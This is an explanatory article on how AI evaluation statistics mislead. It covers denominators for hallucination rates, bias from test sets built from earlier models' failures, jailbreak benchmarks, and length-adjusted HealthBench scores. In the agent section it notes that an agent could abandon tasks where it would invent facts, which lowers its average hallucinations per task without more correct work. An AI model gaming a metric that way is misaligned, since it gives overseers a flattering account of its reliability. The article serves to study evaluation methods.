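On the original mix, the single pair of rates did marginally better than separate rates for each depth. Its errors at different depths had opposite signs and largely cancelled out, so a test on that mix alone would not have revealed them. When the mix changed, the single pair's average error rose about ninefold. Using separate rates cut that error roughly in half, to almost 4 points, which is still large compared with many differences between successive models. Some of the remaining error may come from small samples, since each estimate of c uses only the problems at one depth that Mistral first got wrong.

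The arithmetic problems were already labelled by depth. Reitich also tried GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems without depth labels, using a different kind of extra call in which one model chose between two candidate answers. He grouped these problems by question length. Shifting the mix from short questions to long ones changed the predicted accuracy by about half a percentage point, while sampling noise in each group was 2 to 3 points. Long questions were apparently not much harder than short ones in ways that affected predicted accuracy, so weighting by length could correct very little.

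## Hallucination rates per question, per claim and per answer

In the worked example, reviewers marked one answer to each prompt right or wrong. In practice, a model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, and a long answer can contain a dozen claims, one of them false. A model therefore has several hallucination rates, depending on whether the denominator is questions asked, questions answered, claims or answers. The choice of denominator affects how large an improvement looks, and sometimes which of two models looks better.

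### Errors per question

SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions, each with one right answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports SimpleQA results for two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
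| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on three-quarters of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on only a quarter. Most of that difference comes from abstention. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48 of every 100 questions, and more than half of those answers were wrong. Its errors per question asked were 65 percent lower than o4-mini's, but its errors per question answered were less than 30 percent lower.

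A test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. A model that does not know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right if it names a date, but is certain to score zero if it abstains. On SimpleQA, o4-mini gave 2 more correct answers per 100 questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but also 49 more wrong ones.

### Errors per question missed

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses the denominator in the last row of the table. Its AA-Omniscience test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, originally had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect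 or not attempted. The firm then calculates three figures:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Multiplying it by the share of questions the model missed gives the errors as a share of all questions:

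incorrect / all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

In April 2026 Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model on the test, with 57 percent accuracy and an 86 percent hallucination rate. That rate applies only to the 43 percent of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to about 37 percent of all questions (0.86 × 0.43 ≈ 0.37).

This rate is easy to misread. A news item, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54 percent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88 percent, which it defined as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". That definition cannot be right, because the correct and incorrect answers would add up to more than 100 percent. The model answered about 40 percent of the questions incorrectly.

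The next table applies the conversion to GPT-5.5 and three models from the test's launch in November 2025. Its last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high effort) | 57% | 86% | 37% | +20 |

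GPT-5.5 has the highest hallucination rate of the four, yet it got slightly fewer questions wrong than Grok 4 and many more right.

The models all took the same test, but each model's hallucination rate covers only the questions it missed, either by answering wrongly or by abstaining, so the task mix differs between models. Suppose an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30, for a hallucination rate of 50 percent. Its successor correctly answers 20 of the questions on which the old model abstained and otherwise responds exactly as before. It still gets 30 wrong but now misses only 40 questions, so its rate is 75 percent. If the 20 new correct answers had replaced wrong ones instead, the rate would have been 25 percent. In both cases the rate changes even though the successor responds to the questions it still misses just as the old model did.

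Comparing the two models only on questions that both missed removes this distortion. The same remedy applies when models have been tested on partly different tasks and are compared only on the tasks they share. In each version of the example, the two models have identical rates on the 40 questions both missed. But this comparison needs results for every question, not just totals, and it covers only questions that were too hard for both models.

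The published rates are a better guide when accuracy barely changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The two models missed nearly the same number of questions, so most of the fall must come from Astra abstaining or giving a partially correct answer where Sol would have been wrong.

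In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised set of 3,000 questions whose scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first, with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so Fable 5.2 got about 12 percent of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is those errors as a share of the 21 percent it did not answer correctly, or roughly 57 percent (anywhere from 51 to 63, given the rounding). Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent each, so neither can have got more than about 4 percent of all questions wrong. They also answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the three highest net scores, the lowest of which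 is 64, so the two Gemini models scored at most 64. With so few errors, their accuracy can have been no more than about 66 percent.

A model with very little knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original test, 1 percent, with only about a billion parameters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests a reason. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply abstain when asked a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how reliable its answer is. A model that abstained from every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, and that score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Of those models, even the one that abstained most attempted 42 percent of the questions.

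### From claims to answers

Chatbot users often ask questions that need more than a name or a date. Evaluators can count the false claims in these longer answers, or count the answers with at least one false claim. OpenAI did both for GPT-5 and earlier models, using production traffic (real ChatGPT conversations) with web browsing switched on. The last column below is calculated by dividing the number of correct claims per answer by the share of claims that were correct.

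| | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer | All claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 7.8 |

Per claim, o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o, and per answer it did slightly worse. Both differences are small and could be chance, but o3's longer answers would produce the same pattern. If each claim has a probability p of being false, independently of the others, then the probability that all n claims in an answer are true is (1 − p)ⁿ, and

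probability of at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an answer makes 10 claims and each has a 5 percent chance of being false, 40.1 percent of answers contain a false claim. A newer model with a 4 percent error rate per claim would reduce this to 33.5 percent if its answers stayed the same length. If it made 13 claims per answer, the figure would be 41.2 percent, slightly higher than for the older model. As long as the error rate per claim is small, the share of answers with a false claim stays roughly the same when the number of claims multiplied by that error rate stays the same. The longer answers would still contain more true claims, about 12.5 on average instead of 9.5, with about half a false claim in either case.

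Independence is a strong assumption, because false claims tend to occur together. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get both the birthplace and the career wrong. The share of equal-length answers that contain an error can be as low as p, if every answer is either entirely false or entirely true, or as high as n × p, if no answer contains more than one error. For gpt-5-thinking, the range is 4.5 to 34 percent. Assuming independence gives 29 percent, while OpenAI reports 4.8 percent. For o3, assuming independence gives 70 percent, while OpenAI reports 22.0 percent.

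Part of the gap arises because OpenAI counted only major errors in its per-answer rate but all errors in its per-claim rate. Clustering and variation in answer length probably explain some of the rest. When false claims fall in a few very long answers, they affect fewer answers. OpenAI's chart does not separate these causes. The formula shows how length matters, but it cannot reliably convert one published rate into the other.

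GPT-5's measured improvement also differs between the two rates. The share of incorrect claims was 65 percent lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of answers with a major error was 78 percent lower.

GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 more per claim than per answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the two models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct", but its answers contained an error only 3 percent less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

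The 23 percent figure has two possible meanings. Taken literally, it means that the share of true claims rose by 23 percent, for example from 75 to 92 percent. This is possible only if no more than 81 percent of GPT-5.4's claims were true, since a 23 percent increase from a higher share would exceed 100 percent. It could also mean that the share of false claims fell by 23 percent, for example from 5 to 3.85 percent.

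The second reading seems more likely because it requires a more plausible increase in answer length. Suppose GPT-5.4 made 10 claims per answer. On the second reading, if 5 percent of those claims were false, GPT-5.5 would need to make about 12.6 claims per answer for the improvement per answer to shrink to 3 percent. On the literal reading, if the share of correct claims rose from 75 to 92 percent, it would need to make about 31. The literal reading would require less growth if GPT-5.4's claims had been much less accurate than 75 percent.

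Whichever interpretation is right, the practical benefit depends on how people use the answers. Someone who picks out one fact gains from the improvement per claim, but the gain is very small if they need the whole answer to be free of errors.

### Agents that take hundreds of steps

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, which carry out a task through a long series of actions. The table gives the probability of at least one error in a task, again assuming errors are independent.

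| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

If people give a new agent tasks ten times as long, its error rate per step must fall about tenfold to keep the share of flawless tasks constant. An agent could therefore make fewer mistakes per step than its predecessor and still make a mistake in more of its tasks. A mistake does not always ruin the task, because agents can notice and correct their own errors. But an uncorrected early mistake can spoil all the later work that depends on it, so the share of tasks that fail could be higher or lower than the share that contain an independent mistake.

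Some tests of agents score each task as all or nothing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one called Harvey LAB-AA, which has 120 legal tasks. The agent reads case documents and drafts memos, summaries and similar work in up to 200 turns. Judge models then check the result against a list of criteria, typically about 55 per task. An agent that met each criterion independently 98 percent of the time would meet all 55 in only about a third of tasks. A single material hallucination, such as attributing to a source something it does not contain, also reduces the task's score to zero.

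The firm also reports the average number of hallucinations per task, which distinguishes a document with one hallucination from one with ten. A task that the agent abandons scores zero on the criteria but is excluded from this average. An agent that gave up on the tasks where it would have invented facts would lower its average without doing any more work correctly.

### An outside audit of false news claims

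NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims circulating in the news. A chatbot can repeat the claim, debunk it or decline to answer. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated false claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. The other values in the table are calculated from these figures.

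| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, out of prompts answered | 26% | 35% |
| Repeated the claim or declined | 49% | 35% |

Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose by about a third, much less than the near doubling in NewsGuard's headline. Debunkings also became more common. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) defines "fail rate" as false claims and non-responses combined, and by that definition the rate fell from 49 to 35 percent. Yet the press release for the yearly audit, NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025), states in a heading that the average fail rate doubled, which matches the data only if the term means false claims alone.

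NewsGuard describes the change as a trade-off. The chatbots can now search the web and have stopped declining questions, but they draw on unreliable websites, including some that propagandists set up for chatbots to use. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that the same changes made the chatbots more useful and accurate on some prompts.

The rate among answered prompts doesn't compare the two years fairly either, because the chatbots may have declined the hardest prompts in 2024. Suppose they did equally well in both years on the kinds of prompt they already answered in 2024. The extra 17 false answers per 100 prompts would then all come from the 31 they used to decline, an error rate of 55 percent on those. The whole increase would result from answering harder prompts.

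That cannot be true of every chatbot. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated false claims almost half the time a year later. Perplexity had no refusals in 2024, so a drop in refusals cannot explain its increase in errors.

The claims also change with each audit. NewsGuard's combined fail rate was 40 percent in June 2025 and 25 percent in July. The share of false answers rose from 20 percent in July to 35 percent in August. That 15-point rise in one month is nearly as large as the 17-point rise over the whole year, although the July audit included an eleventh chatbot. NewsGuard linked the poor June result to fast-moving events, such as the war between Israel and Iran, in which false claims spread before reliable reporting was available. Comparing August 2024 with August 2025 therefore cannot show how much of the increase comes from worse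 chatbots and how much from harder claims. Asking current chatbots about the 2024 claims would not separate the two either, because the web now has more reporting on those claims.

The January edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time when tested on 10 claims. If the chatbots still answered nearly every prompt, that is an improvement on 35 percent, but the difference is well within the range of the monthly swings.

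A test from August 2026 had more favourable results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard researchers based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the six chatbots handled the questions better than four search engines did. The test differs too much from the yearly audit to be added to the audit's trend.

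### Choosing a denominator and scoring abstention

A company that wants to know how many false answers its users will receive needs the error rate across all the questions they ask. A user who already has an answer needs the error rate among answered questions, because the model has not abstained. The rate among missed questions is most useful to a developer deciding when a model should hand a question to a search tool. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may work well in such a system.

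None of these rates includes the cost of abstaining when the model could have given a correct answer. One way to combine the three outcomes is to award 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −k for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability c of being correct, then

expected score from answering = c − k(1 − c)

Answering is worthwhile only when c, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than k / (1 + k), where k is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one. With k = 1, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, the threshold is 50 percent. With k = 9, it is 90 percent.

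The best model can change with k, the penalty for a wrong answer. In the launch results for AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 got 39 percent of questions right and 49 percent wrong, while Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16 percent right and 22 percent wrong. GPT-5 scores higher when k is below about 0.83, and Haiku scores higher when it is above. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini beats o4-mini whenever k exceeds 0.04, so the choice is much easier. The right k depends on the task. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that models should never make up facts, but that it is useful for them to try things that might fail in tasks such as writing new software features.

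Any combined score includes such a judgement, which is sometimes hard to see. The firm's overall Intelligence Index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10 percent and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5 percent. A model that abstained from every question would earn the full 5 points for not hallucinating, the same total from these two measures as a model that answered every question and got half of them wrong.

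It is therefore better to publish the shares of correct, wrong and abstained responses separately, so that readers can apply their own k, just as published stratum rates let them apply their own task mix. Questions that nobody could answer from the available information should form a separate stratum, because abstaining is the right response to them. For longer answers, developers can report errors per claim and per answer along with the average number of claims, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, and use the same definition of an error for both rates.

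## Test prompts chosen because an earlier model failed on them

A hallucination rate also depends on which prompts go into the test. Most everyday prompts are too easy to reveal much about a good model, so developers often build tests from prompts that an earlier model got wrong. Such a test puts the earlier model at a disadvantage because it leaves out the prompts that model got right.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), which announces a new default model for ChatGPT, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on two sets of difficult prompts. The new model made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It made 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims on past conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Both figures were widely reported, including in Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*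 (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, also reports significant improvements on both sets of prompts, particularly the high-stakes set. According to the card, the flagged conversations came from users of OpenAI's "prior models", and OpenAI chose the test prompts to show where hallucination is most likely. OpenAI warns that the results do not reflect how common hallucinations are in ordinary use.

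### Bad luck and particular weaknesses

Choosing prompts because an earlier model failed on them distorts a comparison in two ways. The first is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of failing each time it tries any of 1,000 prompts. In one run, it fails on about 300. Its recorded failure rate on those 300 prompts is 100 percent, but if it tries them again, it fails on only about 30 percent. A new model identical to the old one would therefore seem to have fixed about 70 percent of the old model's failures.

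The same bias arises when researchers select on success. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that the best-scoring of several instructions to a model often came out ahead by chance. The bias comes from using the same data for selection and evaluation, so the guide recommends separate data for each.

The other distortion is model-specific selection, which occurs even if chance plays no part. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 prompts. Each model fails on 100 of them, the same 100 every time it is run, and 40 prompts are failed by both. Both models therefore have an overall failure rate of 10 percent. On the 100 prompts the first model failed, however, its failure rate is 100 percent and the second model's is 40 percent. On the 100 prompts the second model failed, the figures are reversed.

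Real tests probably combine the two effects. Suppose the old model always fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts, fails a fifth of the time on another 250, and never fails on the rest. The new model also always fails on 50 prompts, but only 20 of them are the same. It fails a fifth of the time on the same 250 prompts as the old model, and never on the others.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts | 10% | 10% |
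| The old model's 100 failures, as first recorded | 100% | not run |
| The same 100 prompts, run again | 60% | 30% |

The old model's failure rate falls from 100 to 60 percent because of regression to the mean. The remaining 30-point gap between the models arises because the prompts were selected for being hard for the old model in particular, and rerunning the old model does not remove it. Anyone who compared the two reruns would wrongly conclude that the new model had halved the failure rate.

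How far the old model's rate falls on a rerun depends on how much the prompts differ in difficulty. If μ is the average failure probability across the original prompts and σ² is its variance, then

expected failure rate on a rerun = μ + σ² / μ

If every prompt has the same failure probability, the variance is zero and the rate falls to the average. If every prompt either always fails or never does, the rate stays at 100 percent. In the table's example, μ is 0.10 and σ² is 0.05, so the rate is 60 percent.

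### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's test on flagged conversations probably avoids regression to the mean. Its comparison values come from the latest versions of the older models, which implies that OpenAI ran GPT-5.3 Instant again on those conversations instead of counting each one as a failure.

Model-specific selection is harder to rule out. If many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.3 Instant, the test contains that model's particular weaknesses and favours its successor. If most came from older models, the comparison is fairer, although GPT-5.3 Instant may still share more weaknesses with those models than GPT-5.5 Instant does. OpenAI does not say what share came from each model. Selection alone could produce a 37.3 percent reduction between two equally accurate models if the old model's error rate on the chosen conversations were 1.6 times the new one's. In the table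 above, the old model's rate is twice the new one's, but the overlap between their failures is invented.

The gain was larger on the high-stakes prompts, which is one reason to think that much of the improvement is real. OpenAI describes these prompts by their subject and difficulty, not by whether earlier models failed on them. This evidence is limited, because OpenAI may have judged difficulty partly by how earlier models performed, and the new model may have improved more in medicine, law and finance than elsewhere.

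OpenAI had earlier used flagged conversations to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4. In *GPT 5.5*, a blog post on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that testing on existing failures should in theory give any new model a small edge. The improvement per answer was also much smaller than the improvement per claim, so Mowshowitz was unsure whether GPT-5.5 was more factual in general.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports whether a model makes any error in a flagged conversation and whether it repeats the specific error that the user reported. The second measure is more exposed to this bias. Suppose two models are equally likely to name the wrong author for an obscure book. The old model usually gives one particular wrong name, which a user flags, and the new model usually gives a different one. The new model will rarely repeat the flagged error, but it will be wrong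 just as often. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, and the first is better evidence that accuracy improved.

### Production Benchmarks and jailbreak prompts

OpenAI also uses past failures to test whether its models produce disallowed content. Its Production Benchmarks, already in use when it released GPT-5.1, consist of difficult conversations based on real ChatGPT use. OpenAI introduced them because models had come close to the maximum score on its earlier standard tests. It built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, and later added conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, chosen in the same way.

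Failure rates on these benchmarks are much higher than in representative traffic. GPT-5.5 gave a disallowed response in 17.8 percent of the harassment conversations, while OpenAI estimated a rate of about 0.056 percent of turns in representative traffic.

New models do not always do better on the benchmarks. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, the new model scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant in six of eight categories. Two of the falls were statistically significant, from 86.7 to 70.3 percent acceptable responses for gore and from 85.7 to 80.6 percent for sexual content. Averaged equally over the categories, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant each scored 91.1 percent, GPT-5.3 Instant 90.1 percent and GPT-5.5 Instant 85.7 percent. (These results exclude the additional safeguards in the live product.)

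The older models are not at a disadvantage, probably because the benchmarks already existed when OpenAI tested GPT-5.1. If OpenAI has kept the same conversations, they reflect the failures of still earlier models, not those of the four models in the comparison. A test built from one model's failures is most unfair to that model, but it can still be a reasonable way to compare two later models, as long as neither resembles the original much more than the other does.

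OpenAI checks significance with a McNemar test, which uses only the conversations on which two models got different verdicts and tests whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The test cannot correct for biased selection. In the earlier example of two equally good models, each model fails 60 of the 1,000 prompts that the other passes. A test set made up of the first model's 100 failures includes all 60 prompts that only the first model fails and none that only the second fails, so the difference is highly significant even though the models are equally good.

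OpenAI acknowledges the bias most directly in its results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. One test in the GPT-6 Astra card used a fixed set of prompts that other AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI calls "expected" because the prompts were written to defeat earlier models.

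Astra could also have an advantage because it trained on similar attacks. To check this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data, but even those prompts were written to defeat older models. A second test is fairer in this respect because the attacker adapts to the replies of the model being tested. Astra improved on its predecessors on that test too.

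### How large the bias can be

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect with 18 language models that are small by current standards. They used an algorithm that removes test questions that are easy for a given model, and ran it with each of the 18 models in turn. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full set. On the questions left after filtering with one of the strongest models, no model scored above 45 percent.

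Filtering questions with a model hurt that model most. All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking when tested on questions filtered with the same underlying model, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Part of this instability was noise, because scores on the hardest sets were so close that a few questions could change a model's rank.

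Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias when people, rather than an algorithm, looked for a model's failures. In two rounds of a test called ANLI, people wrote questions to fool a model named RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored about as well as random guessing on these questions, while RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse. Only a few such tests existed, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about how large the effect usually is.

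Choosing questions because a model failed them also selects for faulty questions. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the answer. Wrong answer keys are a worse problem, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 2 percent of the questions submitted for a test have wrong keys, and a model answers 90 percent of the others correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, the filter keeps 98 good ones and nearly all of the 20 bad ones, so about 17 percent of the finished test is faulty.

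Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, by rejecting any question that leading models could answer and having experts review the rest. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of the test's physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The average accuracy of eight models was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised version of the test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Errors in the original test therefore caused some of the models' apparent weakness on it.

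### Humanity's First Exam

The more recent *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of filter to easy questions. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. The variants had to meet the same standard with a panel of seven models.

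This filter is fairly loose because five models with four attempts each have 20 chances to fail. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of failure, a question would qualify 64 percent of the time, and even at 1 percent it would qualify 18 percent of the time. Regression to the mean should therefore be large, and the panel models did much better when Kelly and colleagues tested them on the finished exam. GPT-5.5 got 84.5 percent right on a single attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83.6 percent.

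Using a panel of several models to choose the prompts also spreads the disadvantage among them. Comparing panel models with successors that were not on the panel is one way to estimate the disadvantage that remains.

| On the panel | Correct | Successor, not on the panel | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.3% | Claude Opus 5 | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% | Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.6% |
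| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.7% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% |

Each gain combines real progress with any advantage the successor had from not being on the panel. Unless a successor was worse than the model it replaced, that advantage can be no larger than the gain. The gains range from 2.7 to 10 points, but the scores have margins of error of about 3 to 6 points, so these limits are rough.

The bias is small partly because models tend to fail on the same questions. In question families where at least three of the 18 main models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61 percent of the failures on average. It would have accounted for 43 percent if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the family. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question.

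Of those 18 models, 16 came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions, so comparisons among them are largely free of model-specific selection. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt. They got an average of 85.8 percent of families right when a family counted only if the model answered all four of its questions correctly on each of four attempts. Failure rates on everyday questions are probably lower, since Kelly and colleagues say they chose tasks to expose blind spots. They add that the later models do about equally well on original questions and variants, but this offers little reassurance about selection, because both kinds had to pass a failure filter.

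The human scores have the opposite bias. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions, and 80.3 percent of their answers were correct. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four had answered correctly. After further checks, they used the same answers to report human accuracy of 90.8 percent on the final set. Some of that rise is luck, because this rule would have raised the recorded accuracy to about 88 percent even if all 315 questions had been equally difficult. New participants would probably score below 90.8 percent, so the exam somewhat exaggerates the gap between people and the models used in selecting its questions.

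### Making the comparison fairer

Developers have to test on past failures to know whether reported faults are gone, and the cases users flag are often the ones that matter most to them. Such tests also need far fewer prompts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, a developer would need about 47,000 random conversations per model. If a harder set of prompts raised those rates to 20 and 10 percent, about 200 per model would be enough.

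OpenAI repeatedly warns that its error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. The warning answers one objection to the tests, but it concerns only how high the rates are, so a reader could accept it and still take "37.3% fewer" as a fair comparison of two models. The remark about jailbreak prompts is more useful because it identifies which models the test disadvantages.

The simplest remedy is to run both models on a fresh random sample of prompts, chosen without regard to how any model did. This removes both kinds of bias but requires more testing. Rerunning the old model on its failures takes less testing but removes only regression to the mean.

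Another option is to include every prompt that either model failed on. In the example with 40 shared failures, the combined set has 160 prompts, and each model fails on 100 of them, or 62.5 percent. Both models should then be run again, in case some failures were due to chance. The set is fair only to those two models. A third model would probably look better than it should, because its failures were not used to select prompts. Phang and colleagues suggest using a varied group of models for the filtering, or weighting the questions that different models select. They note that this costs more and would still select questions with disputed answers.

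A developer can also keep the failures and add a random sample of the old model's successes, weighting each prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the same example, suppose the test includes all 100 of the old model's failures and a random 90 of its 900 successes. Each success had a 1-in-10 chance of selection, so it counts ten times. The new model fails on 40 of the first group and, on average, 6 of the second:

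old model = (100 + 10 × 0) / 1,000 = 10%

new model = (40 + 10 × 6) / 1,000 = 10%

This is direct standardization with two strata, the prompts on which the old model failed and those on which it succeeded. A test made only of failures gives no weight to the second stratum, which contains all 60 of the new model's other failures. The weighted test needs 190 prompts instead of 1,000, but its estimate of the new model's rate is less certain because it depends on about six failures that each count ten times. The 95 percent range is roughly 6 to 14 percent.

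The method works only if every prompt had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Conversations flagged by users don't meet this condition, because nobody knows how likely a user is to notice an error and report it. OpenAI could treat all the flagged conversations as one stratum, take a random sample of unflagged ones as the other, and weight each stratum by its share of real traffic.

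## Scores when the test, the answer length or the setup changes

Weighting by strata works when both models have been tested on every kind of task that matters. It helps less when tests differ in something continuous, such as answer length, or when the older model was never run on the newer test. Analysts then fit a statistical model, usually a regression, to estimate what each AI model would have scored under common conditions. These estimates depend on the form of the regression as well as on the data.

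### Adjusting for answer length

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models answer questions about health. A grader awards points for each item on a list of criteria that an answer meets, so a longer answer has more chances to score. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI started adjusting the results to a standard length of 2,000 characters. Each further 500 characters costs 2.99 points on a 100-point scale, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate:

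adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (average length − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.1: 64.2 − 2.99 × (4,222 − 2,000) / 500 = 64.2 − 13.3 = 50.9

GPT-5: 63.1 − 2.99 × (2,904 − 2,000) / 500 = 63.1 − 5.4 = 57.7

The adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from about a point ahead of GPT-5 to almost seven points behind. The last row below comes from the GPT-6 Astra card, where OpenAI used the same rule.

| | Raw score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
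|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score of the six models and the lowest adjusted one. Astra has the second-lowest raw score and the highest adjusted one.

Some of these reversals would still occur with a much smaller penalty. GPT-5.1 scores only 1.1 raw points higher than GPT-5, and its answers are 1,318 characters longer, so any penalty above 0.42 points per 500 characters puts GPT-5 ahead. Astra overtakes GPT-5.5 only if the penalty is at least 1.36 points.

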